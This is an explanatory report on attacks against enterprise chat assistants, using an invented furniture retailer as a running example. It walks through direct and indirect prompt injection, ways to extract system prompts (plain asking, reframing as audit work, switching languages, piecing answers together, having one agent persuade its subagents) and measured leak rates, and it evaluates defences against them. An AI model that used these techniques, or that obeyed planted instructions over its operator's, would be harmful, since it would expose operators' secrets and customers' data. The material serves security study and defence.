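# What attackers want from enterprise chat assistants: system prompts, customer records and internal documents

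## How an enterprise chat assistant works and where attackers stand

An enterprise chat assistant is a program that answers questions in ordinary language on a company's behalf. Some assistants serve the public, on a shop's website or in a bank's app, and deal with orders, bills and complaints. Others serve the company's own staff, who use them to search internal documents, summarise email and look up customers. An assistant combines a large language model (LLM), which the company usually rents from an AI developer, with conventional software that connects the model to the company's data.

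Attackers may want information the assistant can access, such as the hidden instructions the company wrote for it, customer records or internal documents, or they may want it to take an action, such as issuing a refund. Their chances of success depend a good deal on how the assistant composes its answers and how they can reach it.

### One message, from question to answer

Marlow Home, an invented retailer, sells furniture online and runs two assistants. The support assistant is on the public website and handles deliveries, returns and refunds. The employee assistant is for staff only and helps them find documents, deal with email and look up customers.

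Suppose a signed-in customer asks Marlow's support assistant whether she can still return a lamp. Marlow's software places her message inside a longer text called the context, which is everything the model reads before it answers. The context begins with the system prompt, a set of instructions that Marlow, the operator, wrote in advance and that customers normally never see. These instructions set the tone, state the rules on returns and describe the functions the model may call. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, compare the system prompt to the core logic of a traditional program, with the model as the engine that runs it. After the system prompt, the context contains the earlier turns of the conversation and then her new question.

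The software also searches Marlow's help articles and adds the passages that best match the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Each stored passage is called a chunk, and a long document may be split into dozens. The model learned nothing about Marlow's returns policy in training, so without the chunks it would have to guess.

The model then needs the date of purchase. It can't look anything up itself, so it writes a request to use a tool, which is a function such as an order lookup. The software runs the function against Marlow's customer relationship management system (CRM), the database of customers, leads and cases, and adds the result to the context. The model reads the enlarged context and writes an answer, which the web page displays. An assistant may repeat this loop many times during a longer task.

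The order lookup runs with whatever permissions Marlow gave the software. If those permissions cover every customer, this customer could see other people's orders unless a check in the software blocks the lookup or the model doesn't request it. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that acts with its own wider permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

| Part of Marlow's system | What it holds or does | Who may see or use it |
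|---|---|---|
| Support assistant: system prompt | Tone, returns rules, a $100 limit on refunds without human approval, tool descriptions | Marlow's developers |
| Support assistant: help articles | Guides to delivery, returns and furniture care | Anyone |
| Support assistant: tools | Look up an order, change an address, issue a refund, send a confirmation email | Customers, for their own account |
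| Employee assistant: system prompt | Confidentiality rules, tool descriptions | Marlow's developers |
| Employee assistant: document store | Staff handbook, supplier contracts, pay data, board papers | Handbook: all staff. Contracts: buyers. Pay data: human resources. Board papers: directors |
| Employee assistant: mailbox | The signed-in employee's email and calendar, including mail from outside | That employee |
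| Employee assistant: tools | Search documents, read and send email, query the CRM | Staff, within their own rights |
| CRM, which both assistants use | Names, addresses, orders, complaints, and enquiries that anyone can send through the website's contact form | Support and sales staff; each customer for their own record |
| Surrounding software | Access tokens, configuration files, conversation logs, the search index | Marlow's systems engineers |

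### Why the model can't simply tell who is speaking

By the time the model answers the question about the lamp, its context contains text from Marlow's developers, whoever wrote the help pages, the customer, and a database that many people have typed into. The software labels each portion to show whether it came from the system prompt, the user or a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model's input as a single continuous stream of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text, and the labels are also tokens in that stream.

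Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed with parameterised queries. The developer sends the command and the user's input to the database separately, and the database never runs the input as a command. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far and does not distinguish internally between instructions and data. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks the flaw may never have a complete fix.

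Developers can train the model to rank its sources. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) set out the ranking that most later work uses, in which the system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks text that comes back from tools, including web pages and retrieved documents. They trained models on example answers. When a user's request fits the operator's purpose, such as asking a car-sales bot to speak Spanish, the example answer complies. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked one, the example answer is usually what the model would have said without seeing the lower-ranked text, and sometimes a refusal. GPT-3.5 Turbo with this training resisted attacks up to 63% better, and it improved even against kinds of attack missing from the training data. It also refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks. The researchers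 expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

OpenAI has kept this approach, training its open-weight gpt-oss models to prioritise system messages over developer messages and developer messages over user messages (*Position, Role or Label?*, 2026). But this training doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the ranking, and how strongly models follow it varies. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared eight models on conflicts over formatting, wording and style. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others, putting an instruction in the system prompt made no difference.

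McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), of the security firm HiddenLayer, give the most detailed measurement so far in *IH-Benchmark*. They tested 32 model configurations, five times each, on 2,323 scenarios in which a lower-ranked message conflicts with a higher-ranked requirement. In one group of scenarios, the user pushes against the system prompt. In the other, the conflicting instruction is in text that a tool returns, such as a product description that a retail assistant looks up. On average, the models upheld the system prompt in 84.6% of the user conflicts and resisted the tool's text in 69.6% of the tool conflicts. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 ignored every instruction that came through a tool, while Qwen 3 235B ignored about one in twenty.

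Not all of these failures would be breaches. In the tool conflicts, the models resisted least often over the language or format of an answer (49.8% of the time), compared with 80.3% for restrictions on disclosing information. A detailed warning in the system prompt raised average resistance to tool text from 63.4% to 76.2%, but the models still gave in nearly a quarter of the time on average. The conflicting instructions came from templates, while a real attacker can rewrite whatever failed, so I would not read even a perfect score as a guarantee.

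Ye and colleagues offer an explanation for the unevenness. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify the role label around a passage using the model's internal activity. The training passages were identical apart from the label, so the probes could learn nothing else. When the researchers ran the probes on text that imitated the style of a trusted role, the model's internal activity matched the imitated role, whatever the real label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an assistant send out data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

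A deeper fix would build the separation between instructions and data into the model. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the numerical representation of every data token, so that the same word has a different form as data than as an instruction. This is still a research design, and it leaves a difficulty that *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out. The same message can be data or an instruction, depending on what the user asks for. A colleague's email requesting project details is data when an employee wants a summary of it, but an instruction when she tells the assistant to deal with it.

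### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Direct prompt injection is text that an attacker types into the chat and that makes the model depart from the operator's instructions. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) count an injection as successful when the operator has set one task, the user's text introduces another, and the model carries out the user's task. This applies even if the user's task is harmless, such as getting a summarising tool to write a cheesecake recipe.

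In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that an assistant will later read, so they never have to open the chat. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They tested it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems, and found that text on a web page could steer the model even when a person viewing the page could not see it. The text can sit in a web page or document until a search retrieves it, or arrive by email. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction to approve the application inside a CV that a recruiter's assistant will score. At Marlow, the obvious entry points are the contact form and the staff mailboxes, since anyone can write to either.

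A jailbreak instead seeks harmful output that the model's developer trained it to refuse, such as help with a phishing email. Wallace and colleagues note that a jailbreak often doesn't conflict with the operator's instructions. Talking Marlow's assistant into a $500 refund, by contrast, breaks Marlow's rule but no safety policy. Usage varies, though, and Serpa and colleagues count jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection.

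Prompt leakage, or prompt extraction, occurs when the assistant discloses its system prompt or information from it. Attackers usually use direct injection, with which Yang and colleagues obtained system prompts from over 80% of the 1,200 applications they tested. But Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, caution that success at one aim does not establish success at another. For example, a model that recites its instructions may still refuse to look up another customer's order.

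### Four places to attack from

**A stranger using the public assistant** can type messages, read the replies and try again. At Marlow, this could be anyone who opens the website, including a paying customer with one legitimate account. Nayan and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, a remote client who adapts each query to the last response. Their defence does not cover planted documents or compromised infrastructure.

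**An outsider who plants text** submits a message through Marlow's contact form or emails a buyer, then waits for an employee to ask the assistant about it. If the assistant follows the planted instruction, it acts with the employee's access, which is far wider than the outsider's. The outsider may never see the assistant's answer, so stealing anything also requires exfiltration, a way to move the data to a place the outsider can read.

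**An employee with limited rights** has signed in legitimately. A warehouse worker at Marlow may read the staff handbook but not pay data. If the document search runs with broader rights than hers, she could get pay data by asking an ordinary question about salaries, without any injection. Preventing this depends more on how permissions are designed than on the model.

**An intruder in the surrounding software** may have found a flaw in the web application or stolen an access token. This attacker may not need to manipulate the model, because the connections the assistant uses also give access to the records and documents. The software also assigns the role labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) stresses that training gives text with a privileged label more influence, so whoever can make the software mislabel a passage can give it the operator's authority.

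The standard catalogues cover much of this under their own names. The first three of the ten risks listed by OWASP (2026), a software security project, are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. The eighth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, is hidden context exposure, which Akamai describes as a broader version of the earlier system prompt leakage category. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the stranger's capability "query access" and the text-planter's "resource control". The matching attack techniques in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue are *LLM Prompt Injection*, which has direct and indirect forms, and *Extract LLM System Prompt*.

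At Marlow, the goals and positions meet as follows.

| Goal | Stranger in the public chat | Outsider who plants text | Employee with limited rights | Intruder in the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Questions the support assistant | Possible, but needs a way to get the text out | Questions the employee assistant | Reads a configuration file |
| Other customers' records | Gets the order lookup to return someone else's order | Uses the contact form to reach an assistant with CRM access | Queries the CRM beyond their own rights | Uses a stolen token on the CRM |
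| Copy of a document store | Asks many questions, though only help articles are in reach | Unlikely | Asks many questions of the internal store | Copies the search index |
| Particular internal documents | No route if the two stores are separate | Emails an employee whose assistant can read them | Finds files the search should withhold | Opens the store directly |
| Refunds, account changes, messages | Talks the assistant past its rules | Triggers a tool in an employee's name | Borrows the assistant's wider rights | Calls the tools directly |

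## Getting the assistant to reveal its system prompt

Attempts to extract system prompts are almost as old as commercial chat assistants. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (2022), by Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro, treats leaking the prompt as one aim of prompt injection, according to Nayan and colleagues. In February 2023 Ars Technica reported that a prompt injection had made Microsoft's Bing Chat disclose its hidden instructions. Yi Liu and colleagues later tried a prompt injection method called HouYi on 36 commercial applications, including the note-taking service Notion. Serpa and colleagues report that 31 were vulnerable and that ten vendors confirmed the flaws. The flaws included unrestricted use of the underlying model as well as theft of the prompt, so 31 of 36 is the success rate for prompt injection in general, not for prompt theft alone.

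Researchers soon turned to custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone can set up with their own instructions and publish in OpenAI's store. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, extracted system prompts and accessed files that the builders had uploaded. Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, tested 14,904 custom GPTs for seven weaknesses. According to the study's data record, *A First Look at Security and Privacy Risks in OpenAI's Custom GPT Ecosystem*, 92.20% were vulnerable to system prompt leakage. Only the rate for role-play attacks was higher, at 96.51%. Public GitHub repositories now collect the system prompts of more than 30 AI products, including the coding tools Cursor and Devin.

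### The main classes of attempt

The simplest way to get a system prompt is to ask for it. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that chooses among 28 fixed techniques, tries them on a model and learns which ones work there. Of the 41 commercial models tested, 33 described their instructions after a single direct question. The other eight, mostly GPT models from OpenAI, took several turns. The project began with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which disclosed 6,973 tokens of its system prompt on request. Its subagents, the helpers to which it delegates work, refused at first, so the researchers had Claude Code persuade them.

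If a plain request fails, the attacker can present it as ordinary work, such as auditing or editing the hidden instructions. The attacker can also change the language or format of the request or the answer. Zheng and colleagues, drawing on earlier research into how safety training fails, give two reasons why these tactics help. Training covers a limited range of requests, so a model that refuses a familiar wording may not recognize the same request in an unusual form. Training a model to be helpful also conflicts with training it to keep secrets, and persuasion exploits that conflict.

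Other attackers collect the prompt in pieces. A stranger might ask Marlow's assistant what it can help with, then when it approves refunds, and later how it handles angry customers. Any customer could ask these questions, but the answers together describe a good part of the system prompt. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, extracting the prompt took an average of 4.8 turns with closed models, which outsiders can reach only through their developers' services. It took 2.4 turns with downloadable models and 1.3 with versions that hobbyists had retrained.

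Adapting an attack to its target seems to help mainly when a model's system prompt is hard to extract. Zheng and colleagues compared their adaptive agent with Raccoon, a fixed catalogue of handwritten attacks, on four models with a known system prompt. They scored how closely each extracted text matched the original's meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. Raccoon did better on the easiest model, DeepSeek V3, scoring 0.95 to the agent's 0.75. On the hardest, GPT-4o, the agent scored slightly higher, with 0.73 to Raccoon's 0.70.

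An attacker can also infer the instructions from an assistant's answers to ordinary questions, without getting it to quote them. Yang and colleagues call this prompt stealing and treat it separately because it mainly helps someone imitate the product.

### Confirming and scoring an extraction

When a model outputs what appear to be its instructions, the text may be invented, and the attacker has no original to compare it with. The best confirmation comes from the developer, whom Yang and colleagues contacted where they could. Otherwise, they sent the same query ten times. If at least seven answers contained suspected prompt text with the same meaning, two researchers reviewed the logs separately, and the team counted a leak only when both agreed.

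Zheng and colleagues automated a similar check. They turned each extracted text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how closely the embeddings matched. Their consistency score averages the similarity between repeated attempts with one technique and the similarity between attempts with different techniques. They counted a score of 0.7 or more as a successful extraction, and all 41 models reached that threshold.

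Where the real prompt was available, the extracted text mostly matched it closely. The text extracted from xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.89 for similarity to the prompt xAI had published. Two open-source coding assistants, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, scored 0.87 and 0.67 against their source code. In controlled tests, consistency correlated with similarity to the true prompt at 0.94.

But a model can be consistently wrong. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one, whatever technique the agent used. The researchers also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. A model reached this way may have no system prompt from an operator, in which case a stable answer could describe habits learned in training. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures agreement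 rather than accuracy when the original prompt isn't public.

The study's own grading shows that its 100% success rate includes many limited disclosures. Only Grok, 2% of the sample, produced verbatim text. Another 29% gave detailed rules and priorities, and 68% gave little beyond a basic identity and generic guidelines.

Researchers usually grade leakage as verbatim, near-verbatim or semantic (different wording but the same content). They detect verbatim copies by exact matching and near-verbatim copies with measures of word overlap such as ROUGE-L. For semantic leakage, they compare embeddings or ask another language model to judge.

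Word overlap can be a badly misleading measure of whether a system prompt has been extracted correctly. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, give the example of an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarise coming events. A version that repeats the sentence but tells the agent to refuse every step scores 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, while a faithful paraphrase in another format scores 27. Even BertScore, which uses a language model to compare meaning, gives the wrong version a higher score, 96.7 against 86.5. Li and colleagues therefore also check for the keywords that carry the prompt's structure, and test whether an assistant running on the extracted text behaves like the original.

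They also found that an established attack recovers less of the system prompt as prompts grow from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000, and when the application returns only the final answer, without the model's reasoning and tool requests. Marlow's assistants would have long prompts full of tool descriptions, so tests on short prompts may overstate how much of them a stranger could copy.

### Leakage from 1,200 live applications

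Yang and colleagues ran the broadest test of finished products. They chose 200 applications from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi, Baidu's AgentBuilder and Tencent's Yuanqi. They stratified the sample by popularity, function and category. Some applications were little more than a system prompt, while others also had tools and workflows.

The extraction queries came from public collections, so the attacks needed no special skill. With the checks described above, the leak rate ranged from 81.0% on one platform to 93.5% on another. Altogether, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications (89%) leaked their prompts, close to the 92% that Ogundoyin and colleagues found among custom GPTs. All the leaked prompts revealed how the application worked, and a few contained credentials.

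About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions telling the model to keep the prompt secret, some of them emphatic, so such an instruction doesn't guarantee secrecy. We can't judge from this figure how much the instructions help, because the researchers never saw the prompts of the applications that didn't leak. The instructions would look useful if nearly all of those applications had them, but worthless if only half did.

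All six platforms acknowledged the reports. Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities. OpenAI, however, says in its published policy that model safety problems fit poorly in a bug bounty programme because they are not separate bugs that engineers can fix directly. The researchers also wrote to 368 developers, and many of those who replied were surprised that a user could obtain the prompt.

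### One secret in 363 models

Serpa and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown prompts by writing the system prompt themselves. In their audit, Nevan, they gave each model a random string of 16 letters and digits and an order never to reveal it in any form. They tested the 363 text models in OpenRouter's catalogue as of 6 October 2026, after removing duplicates. An AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, steered by a human researcher, tried to get the string out of each model. Only the exact string counted as a capture, so nobody had to judge whether a vague answer was a leak.

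The agent captured the string from 296 models, or 82% of the catalogue. Another 50 answered, but their answers never contained it, and the researchers list these models as pending. They discarded the remaining 17, which they could not test with text prompts. Among the other 346, the capture rate was 86%.

Attacks on most of the models succeeded quickly. Ready-made techniques produced 234 captures, and the agent added 59 while running unattended for about five and a half hours. The researcher then guided the agent in attacking the remaining models, but roughly 2,700 more conversations produced only one more capture.

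The pending group includes many of the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7. Older models from the same companies, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.5, revealed the string. Age does not fully explain the difference, since GPT-5.1 revealed the string but the older GPT-5 did not.

A capture shows that the model followed a user's request over an explicit instruction in its system prompt at least once. The model might not do so every time, and it might not disclose something recognisably sensitive, such as a password, which could trigger other safeguards. A model with a pending result may still be insecure, because the agent may have missed a technique that works, and the exact-match rule ignores partial, encoded and paraphrased leaks.

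The audit also doesn't show which techniques work better than others. Of the 300 captures, including those from four models released after the catalogue closed, 170 involved a language other than English, and 119 of those involved French. But the agent tried French first and moved on from each model once it had the string, so it tried the other languages only on models where French had failed.

| | Yang and colleagues | Serpa and colleagues |
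|---|---|---|
| Target | 1,200 live applications | 363 models without an application around them |
| System prompt | The developer's own, unknown to the researchers | Written by the researchers, with a random secret |
| Method | Public extraction queries, ten times each | An agent that changes technique after failures |
| Evidence of success | Developer's confirmation, or consistent answers and two reviewers | The exact string in one reply |
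| Result | 1,064 leaked (89%) | 296 captured (82%), 50 pending, 17 discarded |
| Main uncertainty | Some confirmed text may be incomplete or invented | A random string may not stand for real secrets |

The two percentages are close, but they measure different things. An application might paraphrase its whole job description to anyone who asks and still withhold a code. Yang and colleagues would count that as a leak, but the Nevan agent would have failed. For a company like Marlow, the test of live applications is more realistic because it includes whatever protection the platforms had in place. Nevan gives firmer evidence about the models themselves, because every model in it had a clear secrecy instruction and most disclosed the secret anyway. Serpa and colleagues advise operators not to put anything in the system prompt that they would not want the public to read, however strongly the prompt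 tells the model to protect it.

### Attention drift

Yang and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier tokens in its context as it produces the next one. They combined 10 system prompts, 100 secrecy instructions and 200 extraction queries, which makes 200,000 cases for each of three small open-weight models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For each case they calculated a defence attention ratio:

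DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

Here A_def is the average attention from the answer to the tokens of the secrecy instruction, and A_adv is the average to the tokens of the attacker's query. The ratio tended to be lower in successful attacks, even at the first token of the answer. The researchers call this shift of attention from the instruction to the query "attention drift".

They traced it through the steps of the calculation. The model scores each earlier token by how well it matches what the model is about to write. Since the model is about to answer the user, the user's words tend to match slightly better than a rule further up. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares of attention. It works with exponentials, so it enlarges small differences and almost ignores tokens with negative scores. Yang and colleagues approximate the total attention going to the attack, divided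 by the total going to the defence, as:

P_A / P_D ≈ e^(μ_A − μ_D) × (n_A × ρ_A) / (n_D × ρ_D)

In this formula, n is the number of tokens in each passage, ρ is the share of them with a score of zero or more, and μ is the average of those scores. With the researchers' reported averages and passages of equal length, the attack gets only about 1.2 to 1.6 times as much attention as the defence. The gap is much larger in their illustrated example of a successful attack, where the secrecy instruction gets almost no attention. The averages therefore probably miss part of the explanation, such as a few tokens with very high scores.

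Low attention to the instruction could also be a symptom of compliance rather than its cause, because a model that is going to comply with a request will naturally attend to that request. Yang and colleagues obtained better evidence when they designed a defence, by changing the attention and seeing whether leakage changed too.

### Defences and their cost

A defence is of little use if it spoils the assistant's ordinary answers. To measure both leakage and usefulness, Yang and colleagues built LeakBench, a benchmark of 50 real-world system prompts, 200 extraction queries for each of the same three models, and about 5,000 harmless questions. GPT-4.1 rated from 1 to 10 how much of the prompt each attack revealed (lower is better) and how useful each ordinary answer was (higher is better). These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B.

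| Defence | Prompt revealed (1–10) | Usefulness of ordinary answers (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| A secrecy instruction | 6.14 | 7.64 |
| Decoys, padding and other additions to the prompt | 5.63–7.09 | 7.13–7.59 |
| PromptKeeper (checks the output) | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| PromptObfuscation (learned soft prompt) | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec (learned vectors inside the model) | 1.11 | 4.36 |
| AREA (secrecy instruction plus a short soft prompt) | 1.40 | 7.13 |

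**Added instructions** are easy to add and rarely harm ordinary answers, but they do little to stop leaks. Zheng and colleagues found the same with larger models when they tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast with known prompts and scored how similar the extracted text was to the original. A generic secrecy instruction lowered the average similarity from 0.72 to 0.68, though it rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.5. Describing the known types of attack in the system prompt, with advice on how to respond, lowered the average to 0.59, which still let the attacker recover a good deal.

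**Output filters** inspect the answer before the user sees it. The simplest kind removes text that overlaps with the system prompt, which works well against copying but less well against paraphrase. Nayan and colleagues ran two automated attacks, PLeak and LeakAgent, against four open models. Without a defence, the attacks recovered the exact prompt in 73% to 95% of cases. A filter cut this to between 0% and 19%, but the semantic similarity between the recovered text and the prompt still ranged from 0.33 to 0.63.

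PromptKeeper instead checks how statistically likely an answer is. If the answer differs too much from the application's usual ones, PromptKeeper generates a new one without the real prompt. In tests by Nayan and colleagues, it stopped almost all exact leaks, but they did not measure its effect on ordinary answers. On LeakBench, it lowered usefulness for all three models. LeakBench's questions are open-ended, so harmless answers vary widely and PromptKeeper wrongly flags some of them as leaks.

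**Learned soft prompts** replace the words of a system prompt with a sequence of numerical vectors. PromptObfuscation trains a soft prompt to produce the same behaviour as the written system prompt, then removes the written text so the model has nothing readable to recite. SysVec does something similar with vectors in the model's inner layers. Both nearly eliminate leakage, but they learn the prompt's behaviour from a limited set of examples and can lose rules that the examples don't cover. In one case study, PromptObfuscation substantially degraded the normal functions of an assistant with many rules.

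AREA (attention re-anchoring) is the defence that Yang and colleagues built on their findings about attention. It keeps the written system prompt, adds a secrecy instruction and places eight trained vectors after it. Training aims to raise the attention on the secrecy instruction at the first token of the answer, make the model give a set refusal to extraction attempts, and keep its answers to harmless questions close to the originals. On LeakBench, AREA leaks slightly more than the defences that remove the written prompt, but its ordinary answers are much more useful. Leakage rose when the researchers left out the attention part of the training, which supports the idea that attention is one of the causes of leakage.

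AREA does not fully protect against a persistent attacker. In one test, an attacking model revised its queries up to 90 times, keeping whichever query came closest to the true prompt at each step. This test was harsher than a real attack, because a real attacker could not see the true prompt to make that choice. The similarity between the leaked text and the prompt rose to about 0.67, mostly through paraphrase.

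Training the vectors takes only about nine minutes per prompt on one high-end graphics processor, but it requires access to the model's weights. Marlow rents its model, so it would have to rely on the provider. In a case study with an agent framework that did not accept soft prompts, the researchers converted the vectors into ordinary text. Leakage stayed well below the undefended level and the assistants kept working normally, so a version for rented models may be possible.

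**Query-based detection** screens the user's messages and blocks suspicious ones before they reach the model. A general prompt injection detector may not be enough, because many extraction queries look like harmless requests. DataSentinel, one such detector, caught only 38.3% of the extraction queries in LeakBench.

Nayan and colleagues designed AdvGuard for this purpose. A small language model first scores each message by itself. AdvGuard then links messages in a session that are similar in meaning, and a statistical test picks out unusually large or tightly linked groups. Finally, a neural network examines how the messages in a group connect, to distinguish an extraction attempt from something harmless, such as a customer rewording a question. AdvGuard needs neither the system prompt nor access to the model, so Marlow could run it in front of a rented model. In the main tests, it caught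 91% to 100% of attack queries, wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless ones, and added an average of 33 milliseconds to each message. With AdvGuard in place, PLeak and LeakAgent recovered the exact prompt in at most 1% of cases.

However, the analysis of groups starts only once a group has 30 linked messages, and most of the models that Zheng and colleagues tested described their instructions after one question. Detection therefore depends largely on the first stage. On its own, that stage caught at least 95% of attack queries in one set of tests, but only 69% when the researchers mixed the attacks into ordinary multi-turn conversations.

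False alarms could also be a bigger problem in practice than in the tests, which used one attack query for every nine harmless ones. A shop's support chat would see far fewer attacks. If Marlow received 10,000 messages a day and ten were extraction attempts, a false-positive rate of 3.4% would mean about 340 wrongly flagged messages. When the flag comes from the group analysis, AdvGuard also blocks the rest of the session, so a customer with a genuine problem could lose access to the assistant.

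## What a leaked system prompt gives an attacker

Defences against prompt extraction cost money, and some make the assistant's ordinary answers worse. Whether they are worth using depends on how much harm a leak would do, and that depends on what developers put in their system prompts.

### What the leaked prompts contained

Yang and colleagues sorted the contents of prompts leaked from 1,064 live applications. Every prompt revealed the application's task logic, meaning its instructions and operating rules. Other kinds of sensitive content were much rarer. The application counts below are calculated from the published percentages, and one application can appear in several rows.

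| Content | Share of leaking applications | Approximate number | Main use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task logic | 100% | 1,064 | Copy the product or learn its rules |
| Workflow details, such as tool calls and their inputs and outputs | 5.1% | 54 | Find out which tools exist and how they work |
| Knowledge-base content, including private documents | 4.7% | 50 | Read the material directly |
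| Developers' names, email addresses, phone numbers or home addresses | 2.9% | 31 | Impersonate or harass the developer |
| Access secrets, such as API keys and private server addresses | 1.6% | 17 | Use the connected service |
| Internal defence rules | 0.8% | 8 or 9 | Write requests that the rules don't cover |

**Access secrets**, such as API keys, are the most serious of these. An API key is a code that identifies a paying customer to an online service. One popular travel-planning application's system prompt included a key for Amap, a Chinese mapping service, so that the assistant could plan routes. Anyone who extracted the prompt could run up charges on the developer's account from their own program, where none of the assistant's rules or filters apply. A leaked mapping key mostly puts money at risk, but a key to Marlow's CRM could expose every customer. Keys don't need to be in the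 model's input, because the surrounding software can add them when it runs the tool.

**Task logic** is most useful to a competitor. Some applications are little more than a system prompt on top of a rented model, so anyone who has the prompt has most of the product. Marlow has less to lose because its support assistant also relies on help articles, the CRM and the order tools, and a rival furniture shop would gain little from its returns rules.

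A dishonest customer might gain more. Marlow's prompt includes the $100 limit on refunds without human approval, and someone who knew the figure could keep a false claim just below it. They would also know which rule to persuade the model to ignore to get a larger refund, though this could work only if the refund software didn't enforce the limit too.

**Workflow details** can lead an attacker to a weak tool. Yang and colleagues cite a disclosed flaw in Windsurf, a coding assistant whose tool for reading web addresses was poorly protected. The leaked prompt made it easier for an attacker to abuse that tool and send out configuration files.

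**Internal defence rules** leaked mainly on one platform, which had put its own instructions for resisting jailbreaks and injections into the prompts. An attacker who reads them can see what triggers a refusal and word requests to avoid it. If the platform uses the same rules everywhere, one leak would help an attacker against all its applications.

The low percentages may not apply to large companies. Many applications in the study were simple assistants with no tools, while both of Marlow's assistants have tool descriptions in their prompts. A full leak of such a prompt would almost always include some workflow details.

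### What assistants disclose in ordinary conversation

An attacker can learn some of the same things without extracting the system prompt. Akamai, a security company that sells a firewall for AI applications, put simple questions to the public assistants on more than 170 websites from Cisco's list of the 500,000 most popular domains. All the assistants came from specialist chatbot vendors, which Akamai expected to have better protection than companies that build their own.

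The researchers asked each question in a single message, with no earlier conversation. They did not use prompt injection or try to extract the system prompt.

| Question | Informative answers | What the assistants said |
|---|---|---|
| What can you do? | 85% | Listed tasks, products or workflows |
| What are you not allowed to do? | 40% | Often named types of forbidden request |
| Can you search documents or a knowledge base? | 54% | All said yes |
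| Can the platform take in material from ticketing, support or documentation systems? | 56% | 37% of these said yes |
| Do you have access to private or confidential data? | 73% | All said no |
| Can you act through connected systems? | 45% | 24% of these said yes |
| Which tools do you have? (asked of a smaller group) | 50% | Described or listed tools |

These figures include clear "no" answers, which Akamai counted as successful. Only about 11% of the assistants asked about connected systems said they could act through them, and about 21% of those asked about outside material said the platform could take it in. The 85% is also less alarming than it looks, because a support assistant is supposed to tell customers what it can do.

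An attacker may benefit most from learning from the prompt whether the assistant reads material written by outsiders. If support tickets feed its knowledge base, a stranger could submit a ticket containing planted instructions and wait for the assistant to retrieve it.

Akamai describes its results as a lower bound because a patient attacker could ask follow-up questions and combine the answers. That is reasonable for the amount of information assistants will give out, but some of that information may be false. In some cases that the researchers reviewed by hand, an assistant responded that it had no sensitive data, though it clearly needed such data for the tasks it had described. A response could also list a tool that the assistant doesn't have.

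Any Marlow customer who asks for help with an order can discover that the support assistant looks up orders and issues refunds, so keeping the system prompt secret would not hide this. Secrecy might hide the $100 limit, although a customer could also find that by trial and error.

### Disagreement over whether a leak is a vulnerability

OWASP gave system prompt leakage its own entry in the 2025 edition of its list of risks. The entry, which Serpa and colleagues quote, tells developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control, and to keep API keys, database credentials and connection strings out of it. A leak should do little damage if the developer follows this advice, and serious damage usually results from an earlier mistake, such as putting a password in the prompt or relying on the model alone to enforce a spending limit.

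Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks in the 1,200-application study as medium severity and gave the researchers bounty acknowledgements. The other four platforms gave no formal rating. OpenAI excludes model safety issues from its bug bounty programme for a reason to do with how to fix them, so the exclusion doesn't show how harmful a leak is.

The disagreement probably comes partly from the organizations' different roles. OWASP advises developers, who can decide what to put in a prompt. Alibaba and Baidu host applications written by other people, many of whom expect the platform to keep their prompts private. For the host, a leak exposes a customer's work even if the prompt contains no password.

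Some AI companies publish system prompts themselves. As of May 2025, Anthropic had a public page of them in its documentation. xAI has published the one for Grok 4.1 Fast, and open-source tools such as OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI also make their instructions public. These companies can be open because a competitor who copies the prompt still doesn't have the model. A small developer whose whole product is a prompt running on someone else's model has much more to lose from a leak.

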